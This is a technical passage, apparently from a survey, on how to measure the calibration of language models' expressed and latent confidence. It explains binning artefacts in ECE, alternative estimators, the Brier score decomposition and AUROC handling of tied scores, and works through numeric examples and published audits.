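Equal-width bins can fill very unevenly. If most of a probe's scores lie above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put nearly all the answers in the top bin and leave a handful in each of the others. Equal-mass bins instead each contain the same number of answers. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased results in their simulations and recommended them over the usual practice.

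That advice comes from classifiers with continuous scores, and it can fail for stated confidence. In the worked example, ten equal-mass bins would each hold 100 answers, so the 800 answers at 0.65 must either fill eight bins or share one. The ECE formula doesn't specify which, and implementations differ.

- Some programs compute the edges from the sorted scores and then assign every answer by its value. Several edges coincide, the bins between them stay empty, and all 800 answers land in the same bin. The ECE is 0.
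- Other programs sort the answers and cut the list after every hundredth one. If the order among equal values is random, the bins differ by chance, and the ECE is about 0.03.
- Sorting pairs of confidence and label, as Python does by default with a list of pairs, places the wrong answers before the correct ones at each value. Some bins then contain only wrong answers and others only correct ones, and the ECE comes to 0.43.

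The signal is the same in all three cases. A probe with no tied scores would have the same ECE under each of these procedures, so careless use of equal-mass bins can make a well-calibrated stated confidence look far worse than the probe.

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) shows how much the choice of bins can matter. It compares language models' stated confidence with the scores of decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. Switching from equal-width to equal-mass bins raised the ECE of Claude Fable 5.1's stated confidence from 0.073 to 0.123 and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156, but barely changed that of a near-continuous score. Jev, the commercial decision model in the study, had a median ECE of 0.157 with 15 equal-width bins. Sonnet 5's ECE is therefore about half of Jev's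 with equal-width bins, but may be about equal to it with equal-mass bins.

Splitting tied confidence values across bins could explain much of this increase. The tasks had at most 500 items each, so 15 equal-mass bins would hold at most about 33 items each. At that size, the gap between a bin's accuracy and its mean confidence averages around 0.06 by chance. The stated confidence did not change, and the increase is not evidence that equal-width bins had hidden a real error.

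### Estimators that reduce the artefacts

Kumar and colleagues (2019) and Roelofs and colleagues (first posted in 2020) proposed several of the remedies. Both groups worked on image classifiers, and researchers have since applied their methods to language models.

Kumar and colleagues adopted an estimator from weather forecasting that subtracts the expected chance gap. It treats the answers with the same score as a group and measures the squared calibration error. If group $k$ holds $m_k$ of the $n$ answers, all with confidence $c_k$, and a share $a_k$ of them is correct, the estimate is

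$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k m_k\left((a_k-c_k)^2 - \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{m_k-1}\right).$$

For a perfectly calibrated group of $m$ answers, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy averages $p(1-p)/m$, where $p$ is the probability that an answer is correct. The correction subtracts a term with the same average, so gaps due to chance cancel in expectation. With the correction, the number of answers needed for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of groups rather than linearly.

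The correction needs at least two answers per group, so a continuous probe still requires bins, and errors can still cancel within them. The corrected estimate can also be slightly negative. For expressed confidence in the worked example it is about −0.0005, which means that the sample fits better than a perfectly calibrated signal would on average. The correction also estimates the squared error, not ECE. Kumar and colleagues propose a separate correction for ECE, which worked well in their experiments but has no comparable guarantee.

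Roelofs and colleagues propose ECE-sweep, which sets the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins before that happened. Across their simulations, its average bias was about a third smaller than the debiased estimator's, although the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models. They also used ECE-sweep and ordinary ECE to select the best recalibration method for each of ten classifiers. The selection was correct for seven classifiers with ECE-sweep and three with ordinary ECE.

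ECE-sweep assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues justify this for models trained to maximise the likelihood of the labels, as a typical probe is, but their justification does not extend to a language model's stated confidence. Suppose 500 answers have a stated confidence of 0.40 and an accuracy of 80%, and another 500 have a stated confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 40%. Two bins already violate the assumption, so ECE-sweep falls back to a single bin with a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.60. It then returns an error of 0, although the true error is 0.40. Tied confidence values are also a problem, because the method uses equal-mass bins.

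*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) used ECE-sweep for all its calibration measurements on 30 open-weight models. Its signals came from token probabilities, which are continuous, so ties were less of a concern than they would be with stated confidence.

Other methods replace bins with a moving average. Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE is the best-known example. As *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) describes their approach, it estimates the accuracy at each confidence $t$ by kernel smoothing. In its basic form, this is a weighted average of the labels $y_i$,

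$$\hat\mu(t) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, c_i)},$$

where the weight $K_\sigma$ is largest for answers whose confidence $c_i$ is close to $t$ and falls off like a bell curve. A modification near 0 and 1 reflects the part of the curve that would extend beyond the valid range. Without bin edges, a small change in confidence can no longer cause a jump in the result. *ConfidenceBench* therefore publishes smoothed diagrams alongside its ten-bin ECE.

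Kernel smoothing removes the sensitivity to bin edges, but errors at nearby confidences can still cancel, and it requires a bandwidth $\sigma$. Błasiok and Nakkiran's method selects the bandwidth automatically, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixed it at 0.05 for its diagrams of language models, and *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* used 0.1. In the example with confidences of 0.80 and 0.85, a bandwidth of 0.05 gives smoothed accuracies of 0.79 and 0.86, so the diagram shows almost perfect calibration even though the true accuracies are 0.70 and 0.95.

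Results can also vary a lot between smoothing methods. Roelofs and colleagues found that an older method, based on a kernel density estimate, had the smallest bias of all their estimators on perfectly calibrated models but by far the largest on realistic ones. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) adds that smooth ECE does not indicate sharpness, so smooth ECE diagrams made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods.

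### Testing the error on held-out answers

Ordinary ECE uses the same labels to find out where confidence is wrong and to measure how wrong it is. This is why chance gaps always count as errors. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, separate the two steps. They split the answers into five parts and use four of them to learn a function $\hat g$ that predicts accuracy from confidence. On the remaining part, the function only decides whether each confidence is too high or too low. After every part has had its turn, the estimate is

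$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{sign}\big(\hat g(c_i) - c_i\big)\,(y_i - c_i).$$

Each answer contributes the label minus the confidence if the function predicts that the confidence is too low, and the confidence minus the label if it predicts that the confidence is too high. For a perfectly calibrated signal, the held-out labels match the confidence on average, so the expected result is zero whichever direction the function predicts. For any other signal, wrong predictions of the direction reduce the result, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true calibration error, at least on average.

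How close the estimate comes to the true error depends on $\hat g$. In the example with 0.80 and 0.85, a function that predicts each value's accuracy separately gives the correct error of 0.10. A function that predicts 0.825 for every answer gets the direction of the error wrong at both values and gives −0.10, which Berta and colleagues would report as 0. Their default function starts with a simple rescaling of the scores and adds a correction from decision trees.

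V-ECE was tested on the scores of 176 real two-class classifiers, with simulated labels so that the true error was known. Most estimators that are fitted and evaluated on the same answers overestimated the true error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for V-ECE and its variants. The typical V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true error.

For the present comparison, V-ECE's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. It was statistically tied with ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins when estimating the absolute error, which is the quantity ECE targets. When Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models on each dataset by that error, the estimators that reuse the same answers did better than V-ECE. Comparing latent and expressed confidence also means ranking them, and two lower bounds can't establish that ranking on their own, because the signal with the lower estimate may have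 errors that are harder for $\hat g$ to find. The test used tabular classifiers, many of them already well calibrated (the median true error was 0.012), so the results may not carry over to badly overconfident language models.

A simpler option for expressed confidence is to group the answers by the exact value stated, which needs no bins. Kumar and colleagues define the calibration error of a signal with finitely many values this way. It removes both the edge artefact and the cancellation between different values, but rare values form tiny groups. Suppose 300 answers have 21 different stated values, of which three cover 85 answers each and the others share the remaining 45. Even with perfect calibration at an accuracy near 0.7, the expected ECE is about 0.07, and the 45 rare answers account for half of it. Combining rare values with their neighbours helps, provided that the researcher fixes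 the rule before looking at the labels.

### Judging a difference between the two signals

None of these estimators works equally well for continuous and discrete signals, so using the same one for both does not automatically make the comparison fair. Two checks compensate for much of this difference.

The first check estimates the ECE each signal would have if it were perfectly calibrated. It keeps the real scores and bins but replaces the real labels with simulated ones, so that an answer with a confidence of 0.70 counts as correct with probability 0.70. Averaging the ECE over many simulations gives the estimate. In the earlier example with 300 answers, this would be 0.08 for the probe and 0.03 for the stated confidence. An observed ECE of 0.08 would then be consistent with perfect calibration for the probe but would suggest miscalibration in the stated confidence.

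In the second check, the researcher sorts the answers by probe score and cuts the list into groups of the same sizes as the stated-value groups. Chance gaps are then similar for both signals, but the wide groups let more of the probe's positive and negative gaps cancel, which lowers its ECE. A probe that still has the higher ECE is probably worse calibrated. In the worked example, the groups contain 200 and 800 answers, and the probe's ECE is still 0.285, compared with 0 for expressed confidence.

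Repeating the calculation with different bins is also useful, because both the order of the models and the margins between them can change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested a decision model's original confidences and two recalibrated versions under five binning rules. The ECE of the original ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, and the order of the three never changed. However, the gap between the two recalibrated versions shrank from 0.035 with ten equal-width bins to 0.014 with ten equal-mass bins. The finding that the original was the worst calibrated is therefore well supported, but the difference between the two recalibrated versions is much less certain.

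Large differences usually remain after such changes. Kim and Kang found an average gap of about 0.3 between stated confidence and token probability, and the choice of estimator hardly affected it. Detecting small differences takes far more data than most studies have. Roelofs and colleagues simulated how often a test would detect miscalibration. With fewer than 500 examples, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 examples. (They measured error as a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.) A difference of 0.02 between two signals on a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence that either is better calibrated.

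With enough answers and suitable bins, comparing ECE can show whether latent or expressed confidence is closer to the observed accuracy on a given dataset. In the worked example, expressed confidence is clearly closer, and anyone who needs to read a single score as a probability should prefer it. But a low ECE is not evidence of discrimination, since always reporting the base rate also gives an ECE of zero, as Wang and colleagues note.

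## The Brier score and its two parts

Unlike ECE, the Brier score also rewards discrimination, and it needs no bins. If $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is its label (1 or 0), the score is the mean squared difference between them:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect signal scores 0, and a signal that is always 0.5 scores 0.25. In the worked example, expressed confidence scores 0.230 and latent confidence scores 0.262, so the latent signal looks slightly worse. More than half of the latent score comes from the 180 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.90, each of which has a squared error of 0.81.

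Brier (1950) proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for weather forecasts such as "70% chance of rain". His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern value for the same forecasts. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) calls the modern version the half-Brier score to distinguish it from the original. Readers comparing Brier scores across papers should check which version each uses.

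### Why the true probability gets the best score

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by reporting something other than what they believed. Suppose an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the reported confidence is $c$. The expected squared error is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The report affects only $(c-p)^2$, which is zero when $c = p$ and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

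Many plausible scores are not proper. If the probability $p$ that an answer is correct is 0.7, the expected absolute difference between confidence and label is 0.42 for a report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1, so absolute error rewards overconfidence. The expected Brier score is 0.21 for a report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1, so the accurate report scores better.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score also distinguishes an informative calibrated signal from a constant report of the base rate. If half of a model's answers are correct with probability 0.90 and the other half with probability 0.30, reporting these values scores 0.15 and reporting 0.60 for every answer scores 0.24. Researchers who choose a prompt or train a model by minimising ECE can't do better than a model that always states its average accuracy.

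The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. However, its penalty for a wrong answer with a confidence of 1 is infinite, while the Brier score is at most 1 for any answer. Language models often state 100% confidence, so researchers would have to cap the stated values before using the logarithmic score, and the result would depend on the cap.

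### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score of 0.262 doesn't reveal whether a signal's values are too high or whether they fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts that measure each problem separately.

Put all answers with the same confidence into one group. Group $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, all with confidence $c_k$, and a share $a_k$ of them is correct. By the same algebra as before, with $a_k$ in place of $p$, the mean squared error within the group is

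$$(c_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k).$$

The term $a_k(1-a_k)$ is the variance of the labels within the group. If $\bar y$ is the base rate, the variance of all the labels together is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$. This total equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the groups' accuracies around $\bar y$. Averaging the squared errors over all groups and substituting gives

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

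Reliability measures calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. It uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between groups, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the labels, so it is the same for both signals if they are scored on the same answers.

| Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
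|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.24 | 0.230 |
| Latent | 0.1196 | 0.0975 | 0.24 | 0.262 |

Latent confidence has almost ten times the resolution of expressed confidence. Expressed confidence still has the better raw Brier score, because latent confidence's poor calibration outweighs its advantage in resolution.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the two parts by replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its group. Reliability is how much this correction lowers the Brier score, and resolution is how much lower the corrected score is than the score from always reporting the base rate. With a perfect correction, the latent signal in the example would score 0.1425.

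As they stand, the latent values score worse than a constant report of 0.60, which carries no signal and scores 0.24. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) states that, in general, a forecast beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

A strictly proper score can rank the more informative signal lower because propriety guarantees only that the true probability beats every other report. It doesn't determine how two signals rank when both fall short of the true probability. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score has a decomposition like Murphy's, and warns that either of two uncalibrated forecasts can score better, even if one contains all the information in the other.

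This holds in the worked example. Someone with only the latent scores could build a signal with the same statistics as expressed confidence. They would randomly pick 50 of the answers scored 0.99, 50 of those scored 0.90 and 100 of those scored 0.60, and label them all 0.40. On average, 45, 20 and 15 of these would be correct, or 80 out of 200. The other 800 answers would be labelled 0.65, and 520 of them would be correct. The reverse is impossible, because randomly relabelling the expressed scores can't produce a group with an accuracy of 0.90. The latent signal therefore contains at least as much information about correctness as expressed confidence, but the raw Brier score doesn't show this.

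High resolution means that the groups differ in accuracy, but a reader still needs to check that accuracy rises with confidence, because resolution ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always reports the opposite of the truth. Its resolution is as high as possible, and only its reliability term, which is 1, reveals the error.

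### The base rate and the skill score

If a model always reports the base rate as its confidence, the reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. That term falls quickly as the model becomes more accurate.

| Share of answers correct | Brier score of a constant report |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 0.60 | 0.2400 |
| 0.80 | 0.1600 |
| 0.90 | 0.0900 |
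| 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 |

A Brier score of 0.05 may look excellent, but for a model that is right 95% of the time it is worse than reporting 0.95 for every answer. The usual remedy is the Brier skill score, which measures the improvement on the constant report:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

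A perfect signal has a skill of 1, the constant report has a skill of 0, and a signal worse than the constant report has negative skill. In the worked example, skill is 0.04 for expressed confidence and −0.09 for latent confidence.

The correction can reverse a comparison between datasets. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested three saved training stages of the open-weight model Marin 8B, using the total probability of equivalent answers as the confidence signal. The Brier score was lower, and so better, on questions from the quiz show Jeopardy (0.090) than on TriviaQA (0.115), but skill was higher on TriviaQA (0.41) than on Jeopardy (0.32). The model was right on about 84% of the Jeopardy questions and 74% of the TriviaQA questions, so a constant report would score 0.133 on Jeopardy and 0.194 on TriviaQA. AUROC was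 also slightly higher on TriviaQA.

The skill score can't change which of two signals does better on the same answers, because both Brier scores are divided by the same number. It therefore doesn't improve the latent signal's rank in the worked example. For a highly accurate model, the skill score also depends heavily on a few wrong answers, as do ranking metrics.

The constant report can be too easy to beat. Siegert argues that the reference should be the forecast available without the signal. When he replaced the long-run average with a reference based on the previous year's temperature in forecasts of European summer temperatures, the resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043, using a similar score for continuous quantities.

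When a language model is tested on several datasets, a natural reference is the accuracy on each dataset. Suppose again that in the worked example the expressed value of 0.65 belongs to an easy dataset and 0.40 to a hard one. Using each dataset's accuracy as the forecast would then give a Brier score of 0.230, and the skill of expressed confidence would drop from 0.04 to exactly 0.

### Bins return in the decomposition

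The Brier score can be computed without bins, but its parts usually require them. Murphy's formula groups answers by confidence, which works directly for a model that states only a few values. A continuous probe may give each answer a different score, so each group would hold a single answer with an accuracy of 0 or 1. Resolution would equal the uncertainty, its best possible value, even if the scores were random. Researchers therefore sort probe scores into bins and use each bin's mean confidence.

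The three parts then no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that two terms are missing:

$$\text{BS} = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC} + \text{WBV} - \text{WBC}.$$

WBV is the average variance of the confidence values within a bin. WBC is twice the average covariance between confidence values and labels within a bin, and it is positive if higher values in the same bin go with more correct answers. For 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the sum of the three usual parts exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins.

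Ten equal-width bins have a similar effect on latent confidence in the worked example, because 0.90 and 0.99 can fall into the same bin.

| Latent confidence | Separate values | 0.90 and 0.99 in one bin |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| Reliability | 0.1196 | 0.0880 |
| Resolution | 0.0975 | 0.0506 |
| Sum of the three parts | 0.2621 | 0.2774 |

The merged bin leaves ECE unchanged but removes almost half of the resolution, because it mixes a group of answers that is 90% correct with one that is 40% correct. A researcher who reused bins chosen for ECE would greatly understate how well the latent signal distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding the two missing terms to resolution, which makes it less sensitive to bin width, while Siegert's method of subtracting one Brier score from another adds them to reliability. Two papers can therefore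 correctly report different values of reliability and resolution for the same data.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance differences between bins count as resolution. For a signal that is unrelated to correctness, the expected resolution with $B$ bins is

$$\frac{B-1}{n}\,\bar y(1-\bar y).$$

With 15 bins, 300 answers and a base rate of 0.60, this comes to 0.011, which is more than the resolution of expressed confidence in the worked example. Chance inflates the reliability term by a similar amount, just as it inflates ECE. In Siegert's simulation with 250 forecasts and six possible values, both parts were about 0.003 too high on average, when their true values were 0.034 and 0.029. Ferro and Fricker's corrections reduced the average error to about 0.001 for reliability and 0.0003 for resolution. Kumar and colleagues apply the same reliability correction to squared calibration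 error.

Two alternatives avoid choosing bins. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes the CORP decomposition, which fits a curve from confidence to accuracy that may rise or stay flat but never fall. The data then determine which answers are grouped together. Because the curve can't fall, a signal that ranks answers backwards has zero resolution. The curve still follows some of the chance variation in the labels, so small samples remain a problem.

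The other alternative, which *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* attributes to Yates (1982), uses only averages over all the answers:

$$\text{BS} = \bar y(1-\bar y) + \text{Var}(c) - 2\,\text{Cov}(c,y) + (\bar c - \bar y)^2.$$

For latent confidence in the example, the terms are 0.240, 0.022, −0.081 and 0.081. The last term is the part of the Brier score that comes from the signal's average confidence being 0.285 too high. This version suits a continuous probe well, but covariance captures only the linear relationship between confidence and correctness, so it can't fully replace resolution.

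### An audit in which ECE and the Brier score disagree

Ghosh and colleagues used Murphy's decomposition to compare confidence signals directly. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including the 7-billion model both before and after instruction tuning. They used six sets of questions: popular and obscure facts from PopQA, harder factual questions from SimpleQA, school mathematics from GSM8K, and easy and hard problems from MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, with 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. They fixed the hypotheses and the rules for passing them before the experiment. To check the labels, a person reviewed 200 automatically graded answers and agreed with 195 of the grades. The other five were correct mathematics answers that the grader had marked wrong.

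The stated confidence in this comparison came from five verbal labels, from "certain" to "no idea". An early version gave each label a value equal to its observed accuracy, which is circular, so Ghosh and colleagues switched to a fixed conversion from labels to values. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model began answering. The third signal was agreement among ten sampled answers.

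They had predicted that sampling agreement would have the lowest ECE, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. On the full test data, the values were 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, respectively. The 95% interval for the difference between the best and worst signals ran from −0.016 to 0.027, so the prediction failed. But each signal's value came from a different set of questions. Only 842 test questions, from 10 of the 30 combinations, had all three signals, and the base rate on these was 0.28.

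| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.171 | 0.15 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.152 | 0.25 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.147 | 0.28 |

The skill scores are calculated from the published Brier scores and base rate. Ranking the confidence measures by Brier score exactly reverses their ranking by ECE. Sampling agreement is 0.006 worse than stated confidence on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low ECE of stated confidence to its closeness to the base rate. They suggest that sampling agreement has a higher ECE because ten samples give a coarse score that is often near 0 or 1.

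Binning probably did not cause the reversal. The parts, computed with ten bins, add up to within about 0.001 of the Brier scores, so little is lost inside the bins. A perfectly calibrated signal spread over ten bins would have a reliability term of about 0.002 by chance. The values for stated confidence and the probe are close to that, so there is no good reason to call either one better calibrated. Their resolution differs by 0.020, about ten times what an uninformative signal would get by chance. The 0.006 gap in Brier score between the probe and sampling agreement is much less certain with 842 answers, and sampling takes about ten times as much computation.

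The result for stated confidence applies only to confidence given with the five labels. The labels' rank correlation was 0.126 with the scale from 0 to 100 and 0.247 with the choice to answer or pass, both below the protocol's minimum of 0.60. Replies on the scale were mostly very high, and reporting 0.95 for every one of the 842 matched answers would give a raw Brier score of about 0.65, far worse than any value in the table.

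The scores in the table were computed after Ghosh and colleagues calibrated stated confidence and the probe separately within each combination of model and question set, which gives both signals information about how hard each set is. Calibration raised the correlation between the two signals over the pooled test data from 0.086 to 0.83, mostly because of differences in difficulty between the combinations. Some of the resolution must also come from these differences. If half of the answers came from combinations with an accuracy of 0.10 and half from combinations with 0.46, reporting only those two numbers as confidence would give a resolution of 0.032, as much as stated confidence achieved. The table therefore doesn't show how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within a single set of questions.

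The probe is only a stand-in for latent confidence. It was trained to predict disagreement among samples, which was often predictable from the question alone. In 12 of 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions, the probe at the first layer where it worked did not beat a classifier based on word frequencies in the question. The best probe from a later layer beat that classifier in all 24, but the protocol had already excluded combinations in which no layer's probe did.

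Finally, the 842 answers are not a random sample of the experiment. The protocol dropped stated confidence wherever a model used fewer than three distinct values, which removed the untuned 7-billion-parameter model entirely. The matched answers therefore come from cases where stated confidence varied enough to be usable, and it could well perform worse on average over all 30 combinations. All the models also belong to one family and have at most 7 billion parameters. The audit is good evidence that ECE and the Brier score can rank the same signals in opposite orders on the same answers, but it can't establish how large an advantage a probe trained on correctness would have.

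## AUROC, tied scores and class imbalance

Resolution depends on how the answers are grouped, and it is the same whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, avoids both problems by comparing answers in pairs. With $n_1$ correct answers that have scores $s_i$ and $n_0$ wrong answers that have scores $t_j$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\right).$$

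A perfect ranking scores 1, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have the higher scores.

The worked example has 600 correct and 400 wrong answers, which makes 240,000 pairs.

| Signal | Correct answer higher | Tie | Wrong answer higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed | 62,400 | 155,200 | 22,400 | 0.583 |
| Latent | 177,900 | 49,200 | 12,900 | 0.844 |

For expressed confidence, the correct answer has the higher score when one of the 520 correct answers at 0.65 is paired with one of the 120 wrong answers at 0.40. These pairs plus half of the ties total 140,000, or 58.3% of all pairs, so the AUROC is 0.583. Latent confidence has a much higher AUROC, despite its worse ECE and Brier score.

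The name refers to the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct answers at or above each possible cut-off against the share of wrong answers at or above it. For latent confidence, a cut-off of 0.99 keeps 75% of the correct answers and 12.5% of the wrong ones, and a cut-off of 0.90 keeps 95% of the correct answers and 57.5% of the wrong ones. Joining these points to the corners with straight lines again gives an area of 0.844. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists and stressed that it requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

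### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether they can be read as probabilities. For the same reason, recalibrating the scores with a strictly increasing map doesn't change AUROC.

AUROC also summarises performance across all cut-offs, while a working system uses one. Suppose a system accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.80. With the latent signal it would accept 800 answers, of which 230 are wrong, and with the expressed signal it would accept none. Neither result can be predicted from the two AUROC values.

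Finally, AUROC gives all pairs equal weight. When a wrong answer moves up past 60 correct ones, 60 of the 240,000 pairs become misordered, and AUROC falls by the same amount wherever in the ranking this happens. But errors near the top do the most harm in a system that answers only when it is confident.

### Tied scores

In the example, 65% of the pairs are tied for expressed confidence and 21% for latent confidence, so the comparison depends heavily on how ties are treated.

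| Treatment of a tie | Expressed | Latent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.260 |
| Full win | 0.907 | 0.946 | 0.040 |
| Loss | 0.260 | 0.741 | 0.481 |
| Left out | 0.736 | 0.932 | 0.197 |

Counting a tied pair as half is the right choice for most purposes because it matches the average result of choosing between the two answers at random. Standard software does this, but custom code that sorts the answers and counts positions may break ties by row order. If the file lists the correct answers first, such code can return an AUROC as low as 0.260 or as high as 0.907 for expressed confidence, depending on the sort direction.

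Without tied pairs, AUROC measures how often a signal gives a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one when the two scores differ. This can be useful to know, but it is a poor overall score, because a model that states 90% for every answer except one wrong one, for which it states 80%, would get a perfect 1.

Models usually state only a few confidence values, but this coarseness explains little of the gap between the latent and expressed signals here. Merging the latent values 0.90 and 0.60 while keeping 0.99 separate leaves two levels, the same number as expressed confidence has, and the AUROC is still 0.8125.

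If a signal has only two levels, its AUROC is the average of the share of correct answers on the upper level and the share of wrong answers on the lower level. These shares are 75% and 87.5% for the merged latent signal. They are 87% and 30% for expressed confidence, where most wrong answers are on the upper level, along with most correct ones.

The position of the boundary between levels matters more than the number of levels. Merging 0.99 and 0.90 instead gives groups of 800 and 200 answers, the same sizes as for expressed confidence, and the latent AUROC drops to 0.6875. More than half of the original gap could therefore come from the uneven split. But a difference of 0.104 remains when the group sizes match, so expressed confidence also separates right from wrong answers less accurately than latent confidence does.

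A coarse scale lowers AUROC only slightly if its levels are well used. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-level scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The AUROC from these ratings was 0.893, compared with 0.911 for a smooth curve fitted to the same data.

Language models often use only a few of the values on a rating scale. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) asked two models to rate the words and tokens of translations with any number from 0 to 1. Every rating was a multiple of 0.1, and for one model, Aya23, at least 97% were multiples of 0.2.

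*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) provides an extreme case. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's hidden states and answer questions about them in words. Each target model in the study had learned to keep one of 20 words secret, and four oracles had to name the word. Combining the 20 words with 100 prompts for the target model and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 samples per oracle.

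After each answer, the researchers asked the oracle for its confidence from 0 to 100. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Nearly all pairs of correct and incorrect answers were therefore tied, so its AUROC was 0.500, and its ECE of 0.783 was the difference between a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.217.

They also asked the same question with five possible answers, from "very low" to "very high", and computed the probability that the oracle would choose each label. The most likely label was "very high" for almost every answer, so the label alone would have been nearly as uninformative as the number. But the probability of "very high" varied between answers, and using it as the score raised AUROC for every oracle.

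| Oracle | AUROC of the written number | AUROC of the probability of "very high" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.516 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.404 | 0.778 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.500 | 0.635 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.531 | 0.813 |

Unlike in the worked example, coarse reporting could explain much of the difference here. It can't fully explain the result for Qwen3.6-27B, because ties alone pull AUROC towards 0.5 and never below it, and this oracle tended to write higher numbers for its wrong answers than for its right ones. The second readout requires access to output probabilities, so it is closer to P(True) than to expressed confidence. A user who sees only the written number doesn't benefit from it.

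Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers can also produce ties. Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and used the share of the most common one as the confidence. At a low sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness), the samples mostly agree, so many answers tie at a confidence of 1. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased AUROC from 0.743 to 0.887 while accuracy stayed at about 0.43. AUROC likely rose because fewer answers tied. Ten samples did almost as well as 20, so the number of available confidence levels was not the main limit.

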